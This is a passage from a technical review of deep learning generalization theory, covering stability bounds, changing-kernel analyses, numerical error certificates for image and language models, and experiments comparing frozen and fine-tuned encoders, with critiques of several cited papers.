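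In the second limit, called the mean-field limit, a differential equation describes how the distribution of the neurons' weights evolves, so there is no need to track individual neurons. Chizat and colleagues compared the two scalings in the student–teacher task with 100 input dimensions. As the student became wider, its test error got worse under the first scaling and stayed fairly close to zero under the second.

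For deeper networks, the corresponding scaling predicts that the best learning rate is nearly the same for narrow and wide networks, and engineers use this to tune it on a small model. Simon and colleagues show the effect for transformers trained on the WikiText-2 text collection. The prediction assumes that real networks roughly approximate infinitely wide ones, which nobody has proved. An infinitely wide network can also fit any fixed data set perfectly, so this limit can't explain how the error depends on the size of the model. The equation for the neurons is not a generalization bound, because the error on new data still depends on the data distribution.

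A third approach replaces gradient descent with Bayesian inference. It starts with random weights and conditions their distribution on the training labels. In an infinitely wide network with the usual scaling, the data do not change the kernel of the hidden features. At finite width the data do change it, and physicists have developed approximations for the result.

A single training example shows the effect. Suppose a linear hidden layer has m neurons with standard Gaussian values φⱼ for this input, and the output is the sum of these values, weighted by independent standard Gaussian head weights and divided by √m. Given the features, the output has variance k, the average of the φⱼ². A label of 3 would be surprisingly large for k near 1, and larger values of k make it more likely. With m = 10, observing this label raises the most probable k from 0.8 to 1.36. With m = 1,000, the most probable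 k rises only from 0.998 to 1.006. With more examples, the size of the shift depends on the number of examples relative to the number of neurons.

Theories of this kind predict the adapted kernel and use it to calculate the average prediction. They assume that training produces a sample from the Bayesian posterior, but ordinary gradient descent stopped after a finite time may not produce one.

### Algorithmic stability

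Algorithmic stability also analyzes the training process, but unlike these models, it gives a guarantee for any data distribution. A training procedure is β-stable if replacing one training example never changes the loss on any input by more than β. The expected generalization gap in the loss is then at most β, because swapping a training example with a new one doesn't change the distribution of the data.

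Hardt, Recht and Singer applied this idea to stochastic gradient descent in 2015. Imagine two runs with the same random choices, on samples that differ in one example. If the loss is convex and the steps are small, a step on a shared example never moves the two runs further apart. Only the steps on the replaced example do, and these make up about one in n. Each adds at most 2ηL to the distance, where η is the step size and L limits the length of the gradient. After T steps this gives

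$$\beta\le\frac{2\eta L^2T}{n}.$$

A linear head on a frozen encoder meets these conditions. With logistic loss and features of length 1, L is at most 1. For a step size of η = 0.01 and ten passes through the data, the bound is 0.2, compared with a loss of 0.69 for guessing between two classes. More data does not lower the bound unless the step size or the number of passes is also reduced.

The first part of this argument fails for joint training. The weights of the encoder and the head multiply each other, so the loss is no longer convex, and a gradient step on a shared example can move the two runs apart. If s bounds the curvature of the loss, the distance between the runs can grow by a factor of up to 1 + ηs per step. For ηs = 0.01, it can grow by a factor of about 21,000 in 1,000 steps, and one pass through CIFAR-10 with one image per step takes 50,000 steps.

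Hardt, Recht and Singer therefore let the step size fall as c/t, where t counts the steps, and obtain a bound of the order of

$$\frac{T^{\,cs/(1+cs)}}{n}.$$

With c = 1, the steps over 500,000 iterations add up to about 14, whereas constant steps of 0.01 add up to 5,000. *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, an essay on this period of research, therefore describes the result as being about networks trained with few, small steps.

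No analysis that ignores the data can do much better for long training, because the same procedure also fits random labels. Chatterjee and Zielinski accept that stability is not guaranteed for every data set, and look for the property of the data that produces it. They propose *coherence*, the degree to which the gradients of different examples point in the same direction.

A linear model with six weights and four training examples illustrates this. Each example has its own feature, and in the "real" data set all four also share a sixth feature that predicts the label. The gradients from the four examples add up on the shared weight, so it grows four times as fast as the individual weights. Training from zero ends with 0.8 on the shared weight and 0.2 on each of the four individual ones. For a fifth example with label −1, the model predicts −0.8. In the "random" data set the sixth feature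 is always zero, so the model predicts 0 for the fifth example.

Predictions are more stable on the real data set than on the random one. Leaving out one training example reduces the absolute value of the prediction for that example from 1 to 0.75 on the real data set and from 1 to 0 on the random one.

Gradient coherence explains well how one procedure can both memorize and generalize. In a deep network, however, the gradients change as the features do, and coherence has to persist throughout training. Chatterjee and Zielinski found that coherence differed greatly between real and random data in several image networks. But coherence measured during training, like stability measured by retraining, is a property of that run and is not known beforehand.

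### Training outputs and test outputs under a changing kernel

In *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, Elon Litman and Gabe Guo keep the equations of the linearized network but let the kernel change. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the training outputs, then for very small steps

$$\frac{du_S}{dt}=-K_{SS}(t)\,g(t),\qquad \frac{du_Q}{dt}=-K_{QS}(t)\,g(t).$$

The first equation describes the outputs on the training inputs, and the second describes the outputs on any set of test inputs. Both are exact even in the feature-learning regime, because K(t) is the tangent kernel at the current weights.

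Training cannot change some patterns of error on the training set. Suppose a training set contains the same image twice, once labeled +1 and once labeled −1. The network gives both copies the same output, so training cannot change the difference between their errors. The errors that remain push the weights in opposite directions and cancel, so they do not affect any test output. Litman and Guo call the set of all such patterns the *reservoir* and the remaining directions the *signal channel*, and they prove that errors in the reservoir have no effect on predictions for any test set.

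They use this to explain why label noise can be harmless. The exact statement covers little, because the reservoir is empty if K_SS has full rank, which is normally needed to fit arbitrary labels. In practice they rely on directions in which training makes almost no progress. Noise that the network does fit can still harm its predictions. For a fixed kernel, their formula for a network that fits all the noisy labels contains a positive error term proportional to the noise variance.

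The analysis uses the randomness of minibatches to bound the effect of noise in the signal channel. Over a training time T, a genuine pattern moves the test outputs by an amount proportional to T, while noise moves them by at most on the order of T/√n + √(ηT/b), where n is the number of training examples, η is the learning rate and b is the batch size. The factor 1/√n depends on the assumption that replacing two training examples changes the relevant part of the gradient by only about 1/n. This assumption is a form of algorithmic stability, so the proof assumes much of what it would have to establish for a jointly trained network.

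Their central theorem links the two sets of outputs. For squared loss, over any period from s to T,

$$u_Q(T)-u_Q(s)=A\,\big(u_S(T)-u_S(s)\big).$$

The matrix A comes from adding up the effects of K_SS and K_QS along the training path. When the kernel is fixed, A reduces to K_QS K_SS⁻¹, the matrix from kernel regression.

Litman and Guo tested the theorem on a network whose kernel changed by up to 4.8 times its initial size during training, and by 2.4 times at the end. In the lazy regime, the change would be close to zero. The test outputs calculated from the training outputs had a correlation of 0.991 with the network's actual test outputs and a relative error of 0.165. Because the theorem is exact, this error must come from finite steps, numerical approximations or departures from the theorem's assumptions. The test is good evidence that the equations remain usable when features change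 a lot.

### A guarantee in advance or an account afterwards

The relation between training and test outputs does not provide a guarantee before training, because calculating A requires the kernel between the test inputs and the training inputs at every moment of a completed training run. At that point, one could run the network on the test inputs instead. Unlike in the lazy regime, A also depends on the labels, because the labels affect the path that training takes.

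Some matrix A always maps the changes in the training outputs to the changes in the test outputs, as long as the training changes are not all zero. For example, if the output on a single training input moves from 0 to 1 and a test output moves from 0 to 0.7, then A = 0.7 fits. If the test output had moved to any other number, A would equal that number. The theorem gives a formula for such a matrix, which helps to explain how training examples influenced a prediction, but it does not show that the prediction is right.

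Litman and Guo prove this limitation themselves by constructing two smooth networks that have the same outputs, gradients and kernels on all training inputs throughout training, but change differently at a test input. No quantity computed on the training inputs alone can distinguish the two networks. The memorising encoder is another case in which behaviour on the training inputs does not determine behaviour on test inputs.

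To get a guarantee, they add an assumption about smoothness. If the inputs lie on a surface of dimension d and the network has m derivatives with respect to its input, with m above d/2, the training outputs determine the test outputs up to a remainder of the order of

$$n^{-(m/d-1/2)}.$$

For d = 10 and m = 6, this factor is 0.34 at n = 50,000, and halving it takes 1,024 times as many examples. A related theorem bounds the error on new data, but it also requires a smooth target and includes a constant that grows with the size of the derivatives during training. ReLU networks don't meet the condition because they have kinks. Litman and Guo acknowledge that the bound is useful only if m is much larger than d.

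A more practical result looks one step ahead. They treat each example in a batch as a test example for a step computed from the others. If the batch is independent of everything the optimizer has done before, the average improvement is an unbiased estimate of the improvement on new data, for small steps. This leads to a rule for each weight: update it only if

$$\mu^2>\frac{\sigma^2}{b-1},$$

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of its gradient over the batch. In a batch of 33 with μ = 0.1, the rule updates the weight if σ² is 0.2 but not if it is 0.5.

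On a modular division task, where networks usually memorise long before they generalize, the rule reached 95% accuracy on held-out data after 5,950 steps, compared with 29,450 for the standard optimizer AdamW. When a language model was fine-tuned on preference data with 30% of the pairs swapped, the rule raised final accuracy from 56.6% to 64.1%. Repeated passes over the same data break the independence assumption, so in most training runs the rule is only a well-motivated heuristic. The estimate also concerns the next training step, not the error of the finished network.

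### Average-case predictions and worst-case bounds

Simon and colleagues argue that deep learning theory should, like physics, predict measurable averages, such as the test loss or the curvature of the loss surface, and that experiments should be able to refute those predictions. An upper bound of 100% on the error rate is compatible with every experiment, so it can't explain why a network works.

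Some researchers argue that an explanation of generalization has to involve the training process and the structure of natural data, which worst-case theory leaves out by design. The experiments with random labels support this argument, because the network and the training method were the same in the runs with real and random labels.

Given the structure of the inputs, theory accurately predicts the test error of kernel regression. For full-batch gradient descent with step size η, the largest curvature of the loss typically rises to about 2/η (200 for η = 0.01) and stays there. Later theory explains this value and accurately describes the path the weights take. But Simon and colleagues concede that no theory can yet reliably predict how fast the test loss of a realistic network falls with more data.

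The best argument for bounds is that they hold even when the data distribution is unknown. An average-case formula for Gaussian inputs may fail on photographs, and its past accuracy does not establish how likely it is to be accurate for the next network. Averages can also hide failures. A method with an average error of 5% could have an error of 2.5% in 95% of training runs and 52.5% in the rest. A bound that holds with 99% probability would have to allow for those bad runs. Not every bound has to cover the worst network in a large class, since PAC-Bayes bounds depend on the network that training returned.

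I find this reply convincing about guarantees, but it doesn't show that a bound is a good explanation. Held-out examples also give a guarantee, without any theory of training. With a bound computed from the training data, all the labelled examples can go into training, which is a practical advantage over holding some out. This matters most when labels are scarce, but that is also when most bounds are loosest.

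## Error certificates computed for real networks

A certificate is an error bound computed as a number for one trained network. The obvious comparison is with the guarantee that a held-out test gives for the same network. Göring and colleagues report some of the tightest certificates so far for networks that were not modified for certification, and they use the same method for frozen and trained encoders.

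### A nearest-neighbour vote on frozen features

Their classifier has no weights of its own. To classify an image, it takes the features from the network's last hidden layer, finds the k reference images with the closest features, and returns the most common label among them.

For an independent encoder, they use 80% of the labelled sample as reference images and the other 20% for evaluation. Neither the encoder nor the reference images depend on the evaluation images, so the vote counts as fixed in advance. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following then holds for all seven values of k that they try:

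$$\mathrm{kl}(\hat R\,\|\,R)\le\frac{\ln(7/\delta)+\ln(n_e+1)}{n_e},\qquad \mathrm{kl}(q\,\|\,p)=q\ln\frac qp+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

R̂ is the error on the nₑ evaluation images and R is the true error. The certificate is the largest R that satisfies the inequality. For nₑ = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.0014. An observed error of 20.9% allows a true error of up to 23.1%, and an observed error of 0.9% allows about 1.5%. Hoeffding's inequality would add 1.6 points in both cases, so the formula helps most when the classifier is accurate.

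The table shows the observed error and the certificate, both in percent. DINOv2 was pretrained on unlabelled web images, and the other two encoders on ImageNet.

| Frozen encoder | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-L | 0.9 / 1.4 | 10.4 / 12.1 | 20.9 / 23.1 |
| Vision transformer, ViT-B/16 | 6.8 / 8.3 | 28.1 / 30.5 | 21.6 / 23.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 12.1 / 13.9 | 36.7 / 39.3 | 26.5 / 28.9 |

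These certificates are tight because they are held-out tests. The number of weights does not affect their tightness. DINOv2-g, with 1.1 billion weights, has a certificate of 23.5% on ImageNet, and DINOv2-L, with 304 million, has one of 23.1%. Each certificate bounds the error of the vote, not that of the pretrained network's own head.

On ImageNet-V2, a later set of test images for the same classes, Göring and colleagues report a certificate about 5.5 points above the observed error, instead of 2.2. Sample size explains the difference better than the harder data, the explanation they give. Only 2,000 of the 10,000 images are left for evaluation, and with that number the formula gives a margin of about 5.5 points at an error of 40%. The reference images also come from ImageNet-V2, so the result doesn't cover a vote built on ImageNet and then used on different data.

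### Three terms for a network trained on the task

To certify a network trained on the same labelled sample, Göring and colleagues train additional networks.

1. Divide the training set into five equal parts, called folds.
2. Leave out one fold and train a network on the other four. Call this the fold network, and build a nearest-neighbour vote from its features.
3. On the fold left out, count how often the vote is wrong and how often it disagrees with the fold network.
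4. On separate unlabelled inputs, count how often the fold network disagrees with the full network, which trained on all five folds.
5. Turn each of the three rates into an upper limit with the formula above, adjusted for the extra comparisons, and add the limits up.

The sum is valid because whenever the full network is wrong on an input, the vote is wrong, the vote disagrees with the fold network, or the fold network disagrees with the full one. The left-out fold had no influence on the fold network, so that fold's examples are fresh draws. Repeating this for every fold takes six training runs instead of one, and the reported certificate is the lowest sum over the folds and the values of k.

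This handles the memorising encoder correctly. The fold network gives every image in the omitted fold the feature 0, so the vote is wrong on half of them and the certificate is at least 50%.

The next table gives results, in percent, for networks trained from scratch. The last column comes from applying the same formula once, at 95% confidence, to the full network's errors on the 10,000 test images.

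| Network and data | Test error | Three-term certificate | Certificate from labelled test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, MNIST | 0.6 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 4.7 | 13.0 | 5.8 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 4.3 | 12.4 | 5.4 |
| Small vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 12.3 | 31.9 | 14.0 |
| Fully connected network, CIFAR-10 | 44.6 | 95.5 | 47.1 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 19.4 | 44.6 | 21.4 |
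| Small vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 37.1 | 99.3 | 39.5 |

The paper's abstract gives a gap of 8.0 points between certificate and test error for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, but its results table gives 8.3 for the ResNet-18 and 8.0 for the ResNet-50. The breakdown for the ResNet-50 is also unclear, because its three terms of 5.7, 1.8 and 1.2 points add up to 8.7, not 12.4. If these are the observed rates before the margins, the total is about 11.7.

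For the vision transformer on CIFAR-100, the three terms add up to 99.3%: 43.7 points for the vote's errors, 20.2 for its disagreement with the fold network, and 35.4 for the disagreement between the fold and full networks. Guessing among 100 classes gives an error of 99%, so this certificate is vacuous.

### Comparison with a held-out test

Step 4 treats the standard test images as unlabelled, although their labels are public. Using those labels would lower the ResNet-18's certificate from 13.0% to 5.8%. So the three-term certificate is useful only to someone who has 10,000 spare inputs and cannot label them.

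Even then, the guarantee doesn't need the nearest-neighbour vote. Step 3 already uses the omitted fold's labels to count the vote's errors, and the same labels can be used to measure the fold network's own error rate. That rate can never exceed the vote's error rate plus the rate of disagreement, so replacing the first two terms with it gives a certificate that is at least as good. If the vision transformer's fold network were wrong on 40% of the omitted fold, for example, the first two terms would shrink from 63.9 points to about 43, and the certificate would fall from 99.3% to about 78%.

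Most of what remains is the disagreement between the two networks. This term overstates the error because the bound counts a disagreement as a possible new error even when the full network has corrected a mistake of the fold network. One could instead deploy the fold network, which has seen 80% of the data, with a guarantee about as tight as those in the last column. The three-term certificate is for deploying the network trained on all the data.

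### What the decomposition explains

A held-out test measures the size of the error, but not where in the network it comes from. The vote's error and its disagreement with the network can be used to separate the encoder's contribution from the head's.

Göring and colleagues use this to study double descent, in which test error falls as networks grow, rises near the size where they can just fit the training labels, and then falls again. They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 at 1 to 32 times the standard width, with 0%, 10% or 20% of the labels replaced at random. The vote's error fell steadily with width at all three noise levels. Only its disagreement with the network peaked, close to the width where the networks begin to fit all the labels. This suggests that the features keep improving through the widths where test error rises, and that the linear head uses them poorly there.

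Part of the peak may instead come from the difference between the two classifiers, not from the quality of the features, because a vote among 21 neighbours averages out most label noise and a head that fits every label cannot. The experiment also leaves out the third term, the disagreement between the fold and full networks.

Another experiment destroys the class structure of the features on purpose. Göring and colleagues trained fully connected networks with six hidden layers on SVHN, a set of photographed house-number digits, and added the penalty

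$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal P|}\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal P}\cos^2\!\big(h(x_i),h(x_j)\big),$$

where the sum runs over pairs of training images with the same label and h(x) is a hidden layer's output. The penalty is lowest when images of the same class have features at right angles to each other. It puts no direct constraint on the network's predictions. Training accuracy stayed near 100%, while test accuracy dropped towards 10%, the level of guessing, and the nearest-neighbour vote deteriorated along with it. The pattern was the same for four activation functions.

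They conclude that local class geometry is a cause of generalization, not just a correlate. The experiment shows that a network can fit its training data without such geometry, and it is stronger evidence than a correlation across networks. But the penalty acts on every hidden layer, so it may damage much more than the features used in the vote. It pushes the network to treat any two images of a class as unrelated, which comes close to forbidding generalization. They also tested each activation function with only one random seed and one penalty strength.

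A classifier can generalize without tight clusters. In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, the classifier is almost always right on new inputs, even though noise accounts for almost all of the distance between inputs. A nearest-neighbour vote would therefore do only somewhat better than guessing, and the certificate would be above 50%. For such features, a large first term reflects a poor match between the vote and the features rather than poor features.

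In their last experiment, Göring and colleagues investigated why bounds on weights are often loose. They added Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.01 to all the weights of a ResNet-18 and measured accuracy on images from the CIFAR-10 training set. The network's accuracy fell to 67%, but the vote on its features still reached 84%. They infer that the head is more fragile than the encoder, and that this fragility loosens PAC-Bayes bounds, which need the whole network to tolerate noise. The comparison favours the vote if the reference features also come from the noisy encoder, as the set-up suggests, because the vote then adapts to the noise while the head remains fitted to the noise-free features.

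### Certificates for randomised networks

Most earlier certificates cover something other than the network people would use. In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) certified a network that draws its weights at random for each prediction. They minimised a PAC-Bayes bound directly and obtained an error bound of 16.1% on a two-class version of MNIST. This showed that a bound could be non-vacuous for a network with millions of weights trained on only tens of thousands of examples.

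Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, also trained randomised networks, with objectives based on tighter versions of the inequality. They aimed for "self-certified learning", which uses the same data to train a classifier and to certify it. With a prior chosen independently of the data, the error certificate was 21.7% on MNIST and 90% on CIFAR-10, where 90% is the error rate of random guessing among the ten classes. With a prior trained on part of the data, the certificates fell to 1.5% and 16.7%.

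The large improvement comes mostly from holding out data. The first part of the sample is used to train the prior, and the second part is used to train the posterior and certify its error. If the posterior equals the prior, the bound is an ordinary test-set bound computed on the second part, with slightly worse constants.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, found that this is nearly what happens, especially when the first part is large. García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, leave out priors trained on data because, they say, the method becomes equivalent on CIFAR-10 to splitting the data into training and test sets.

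They improve the inequality itself instead. With K as the divergence plus a confidence term, divided by n, one of their bounds is

$$R\le\hat R+K+\sqrt{2\hat R K},$$

compared with R̂ + √(K/2) in the classical form. For R̂ = K = 0.01, the new bound is 3.4% and the classical one 8.1%. García-Pérez and colleagues still describe PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks as significantly weaker than estimates from a train–test split.

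### Certificates for compressed networks

A compression certificate bounds the error of a network that has been compressed to a short description. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) gives an error bound of 96.5% on ImageNet, where random guessing has 99.9% error. It calls its bounds "far from tight" and estimates that a network with 90% training accuracy would need an effective size of about 30 KiB for a sharp bound. At that size, the union bound limits the gap between training and test error to about 26 percentage points.

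Lotfi and colleagues compressed networks much further. They trained in a random subspace of the weights, as Nadjahi and colleagues later did, but learned the quantization levels together with the weights and encoded frequent values with fewer bits. Their 0.38 KB MNIST network has a certificate of 11.6%. The certificates are 58.2% on CIFAR-10 and 94.6% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, the certificate for a 46.3 KB network is still about 94%. At that size, the formula implies that the compressed network misclassifies well over half of the training images, so most of the certificate is training error.

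These certificates are more useful for fine-tuning. When the subspace is centred on weights pretrained on ImageNet, the certificate falls from 58.2% to 35.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 94.6% to 81.3% on CIFAR-100. The guarantee is computed from the training data alone and applies to an encoder that changes with the labels. It bounds what fine-tuning can memorise, taking the pretrained weights as given.

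The compression bounds also provide some evidence about why networks generalize. With shuffled labels, the certified error was 100% at every subspace dimension, because networks that fit such labels take more space to describe than the data. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network had a better bound than a fully connected one of the same size, and shuffling the pixels removed this advantage. Training a ResNet-18 with and without the randomness of small batches gave almost equal certificates, 74.7% and 75.3%. A held-out test would measure the differences in accuracy but wouldn't connect them to compressibility. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this account, which is that the bounds are better for networks with fewer weights, whereas larger networks tend to generalize better.

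### Certificates for the deployed network

Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, certify an unmodified network f with the help of a simpler surrogate h. The network can be wrong only where the surrogate is wrong or the two disagree, so

$$R(f)\le R(h)+\Pr\left(f(x)\ne h(x)\right).$$

Any existing bound can limit the first term, and unlabelled inputs are enough to limit the second. Göring and colleagues follow the same pattern, with the nearest-neighbour vote as the first surrogate and the fold network as an intermediate step.

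The best results are 1.8% on MNIST and 17.4% on CIFAR-10, at 99% confidence. In both cases, the surrogate is a network of the same architecture trained on a random subset of the data, and its own guarantee comes from testing it on the rest. The MNIST certificate is lower than Göring and colleagues' 2.6%, although their comparison includes only the CIFAR-10 result.

Surrogates with other guarantees give worse error bounds. Pick-To-Learn, which selects a subset of the training examples and includes a penalty for that selection in its bound, gives 57.1% on CIFAR-10. A compressed surrogate gives 35.1% and a randomised one 28.1%, but both start from a network trained on at least half of the training set and hardly change it afterwards; the randomised one ends only 1.6 nats from its prior.

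Bazinet and colleagues held out about 9,000 CIFAR-10 training images to measure disagreement. A direct test using the labels of those images would again give a much tighter certificate, about 6.5% for a deployed network whose test error is 5.8%. Their method is more compelling for checking that a compressed version of a model behaves like the original. They quantized two text classifiers to 4 bits per weight, with extra training for one of them, and used unlabelled reviews to guarantee that the error would rise by no more than about 2 percentage points.

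The table compares the certificates in percent. Networks, confidence levels and amounts of data differ, so small differences mean little.

| Certificate | What it covers | Basis of the guarantee | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | Randomised network | Training data | 21.7 | 90.0 |
| Lotfi and colleagues | Compressed network | Training data | 11.6 | 58.2 |
| Bazinet and colleagues, Pick-To-Learn | Deployed network | Training data and unlabelled inputs | 3.9 | 57.1 |
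| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, trained prior | Randomised network | Mostly held-out data | 1.5 | 16.7 |
| Lotfi and colleagues, trained prior | Compressed network | Mostly held-out data | 1.4 | 16.6 |
| Bazinet and colleagues, random subset | Deployed network | Held-out data and unlabelled inputs | 1.8 | 17.4 |
| Göring and colleagues, ResNet-18 | Deployed network | Held-out data and unlabelled inputs | 2.6 | 13.0 |

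On CIFAR-10, every certificate below 20% gets most of its strength from held-out data, and all the certificates that don't are above 50%. Bansal and colleagues' estimates for self-supervised encoders are lower, but they bound only part of the generalization gap. Göring and colleagues' claim to the first non-vacuous certificates on CIFAR-100 holds only for unmodified networks trained from scratch, because Lotfi and colleagues had already obtained certificates of 94.6% for compressed networks, or 44.4% with a trained prior.

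### A partition bound that fails for memorising networks

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025) appears to be an exception to this pattern. Than and Phan compute bounds for 30 unmodified ImageNet networks. They use held-out data only to choose how to divide the input space into 200 regions. They then add a penalty to the training error that depends on how the training images are spread over those regions. For a large vision transformer with a training error of 3.5% and a test error of 20.3%, the bound is 30.0%.

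The penalty is the same for every network: 26.5 points with the paper's best partition (a few rows of the printed table seem to have been swapped). A network that memorised the ImageNet training labels and misclassified all other images would have zero training error, so the bound implies a true error of at most 26.5%, but its true error would be close to 100%. The theorem is meant to cover any network, including one that depends on the sample, so it can't be correct as stated.

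The proof makes a familiar error: it fixes the trained network and then treats the training images in each region as independent draws from that region. This is valid only if the network was trained on other data. In that case, Hoeffding's inequality with 1.28 million images would give a margin of about 0.1 percentage points, and the proof would not need regions.

The 30 bounds lie above the measured test errors, but a fixed allowance of 26.5 points would be enough to put the bound above the test error for most well-trained networks. Bazinet and colleagues computed the same bound for their ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and got 90.6%. Than and Phan also report a correlation of 0.986 between test error and a sum of local errors weighted by region size. They computed that sum on the ImageNet validation set, so it is essentially the test error with different weights.

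### Bounds for language models

For language models, it matters even more which version of the model a bound covers. Than and Phan point out that the 2024 bounds cover compressed and fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 and LLaMA 2. A guarantee for the compressed model doesn't transfer to the original unless someone also bounds the difference between them.

Bazinet and colleagues do bound that difference, but for classifiers. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and the smaller DistilBERT to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews, then trained a compressed surrogate for each to imitate its answers. The loss they measure has a maximum of 0.18. DistilBERT had a test loss of 0.012 and a bound of 0.059. GPT-2 had a test loss of 0.010, but its bound was 0.152, close to the maximum.

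*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bounds the loss in bits using a count of active sparse features (16,000 to 24,000) instead of the number of weights. For GPT-2, the measured loss is 7.37 bits and the bound is 14.84, compared with 15.62 for guessing uniformly among its roughly 50,000 tokens. The measured loss is equivalent to guessing uniformly among about 165 tokens, and the bound is equivalent to guessing among about 29,000. For Gemma-2B, the measured loss is 6.43 bits and the bound is 13.60, compared with 17.97 for guessing. With 32,000 calibration samples instead of 200,000, GPT-2's bound rises to 20.11 bits and becomes vacuous.

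The newest work, *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), extends non-vacuous bounds to a later stage of training, in which models learn from tasks whose answers a program can check.

*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) bounds the error of an optimised prompt. The weights are not retrained, so the setting is again that of a frozen encoder, with the prompt in place of the head. For a 20-token prompt from a vocabulary of 50,000, ln M is about 216, and with 100 labelled examples the bound on the gap is 105 points, which is vacuous. The paper therefore uses a prior that favours plausible prompts. If the chosen prompt takes only 2 nats per token to specify under such a prior, the bound falls to 46 points.

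## Experiments comparing frozen and trainable encoders

Kumar and colleagues tested whether training the encoder makes the classifier better, which a generalization certificate does not show. Both arms of their experiment started from the same pretrained encoder. In one arm, they froze it and fitted a linear head by regularised logistic regression. In the other, they added a randomly initialised head and fine-tuned all the weights. Most of the encoders were ResNet-50s, pretrained on unlabelled or captioned images. The six training sets ranged from 20,000 to more than a million images.

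The experiments measured accuracy on new images from the training distribution and on ten test sets with shifted distributions. Learning rates, penalties and stopping times were chosen using only validation images from the training distribution. The table shows some of the accuracies in percent. The last column is for a third method, which first fits the head on the frozen encoder and then fine-tunes both the encoder and the head.

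| Training data | Test data | Fine-tuned | Frozen | Head first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Same distribution | 97.3 | 91.8 | 97.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, collected in nearly the same way | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL, a different photo collection | 82.4 | 85.1 | 90.7 |
| Sketches (DomainNet) | Same distribution | 84.5 | 89.4 | 91.6 |
| Sketches (DomainNet) | Photographs, clip art and paintings | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
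| Satellite images, North America | Same distribution | 56.5 | 49.1 | 51.8 |
| Satellite images, North America | Africa and Europe | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |
| Average of all six | Same distribution | 85.1 | 82.9 | 85.7 |
| Average of all | Ten shifted test sets | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |

Fine-tuning was better on five of the six familiar distributions, and the frozen encoder was better on eight of the ten shifted test sets. The two exceptions were CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, which closely replicate the original data. The frozen encoder's average lead of 7 points on shifted data came mostly from three test sets, where it led by 18 to 24 points. On the other seven, it led by only 1.2 points on average.

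### Why a new head distorts the features

A model with three weights is enough to show the effect. Suppose the correct output is x₁ + x₂, and the pretrained encoder returns the single feature b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ with b₁ = b₂ = 1, so the feature equals the correct output. The head multiplies this feature by v, which starts at 0. x₂ is 0 in every training input.

With a frozen encoder, v rises to 1 and the model is right on every input. During fine-tuning, v and b₁ change together until their product is 1. With very small steps, b₁² − v² stays at 1, so training ends with v = 0.79 and b₁ = 1.27. No training example affects b₂, which stays at 1. The fine-tuned model fits all the training inputs, but for x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 it predicts 0.79 instead of 1.

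Stopping earlier would not help, because v climbs from 0 to 0.79 and never reaches 1. Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for two-layer linear networks, showing that fine-tuning from a random head has a positive error on shifted data at every moment of training, even with perfect pretrained features. They also checked this on the real networks by using the shifted test data to choose learning rates and stopping times. Fine-tuning then averaged 61.3% and the frozen encoder 67.1%.

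If v starts at 1, there is no error to correct, so training changes nothing. This is why the head is fitted first. On Living-17, a set of animal photographs, fitting the head first reduced the average movement of the features during fine-tuning by a factor of 17 to 19. The method had the best average accuracy on both familiar and shifted data, though it was less accurate than ordinary fine-tuning on the familiar satellite images.

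Another measurement supports the explanation less strongly. In the simple model, the features of some shifted inputs do not move, but on Living-17, ordinary fine-tuning moved the features of shifted images by 0.0167 on average. It moved those of familiar images by 0.0188, only about 13% more.

The result also depends on good pretrained features. With an older encoder, fine-tuning could do better than freezing the encoder on shifted data too. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) adds that a frozen encoder cannot learn tasks that require new features, and that fitting the head first only delays the distortion. In its setting, the fitted head does not have the best weights for the pretrained features even with unlimited data, so it still has to readjust once all layers train. The paper instead proposes training the layers at two different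 speeds. Fitting the head first is still used, for example in *FACT* (2026), a method for choosing which examples to label for fine-tuning.

### Newer vision and language models

Frozen vision encoders have improved a great deal since 2022. Kumar and colleagues' frozen ResNet-50 reached 91.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and fine-tuning raised this to 97.3%. *DINOv3* (2025) reports 99.6% on CIFAR-10 and 96.0% on CIFAR-100 for a linear head on a frozen encoder with 7 billion weights, which leaves little for fine-tuning to gain on such data sets. In medical imaging, where tasks are more specialised, the review *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) concludes that detailed tumour segmentation and the detection of rare diseases often require some fine-tuning of the encoder. It also warns that good results with frozen features on well-curated benchmarks may overstate their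 robustness in clinics.

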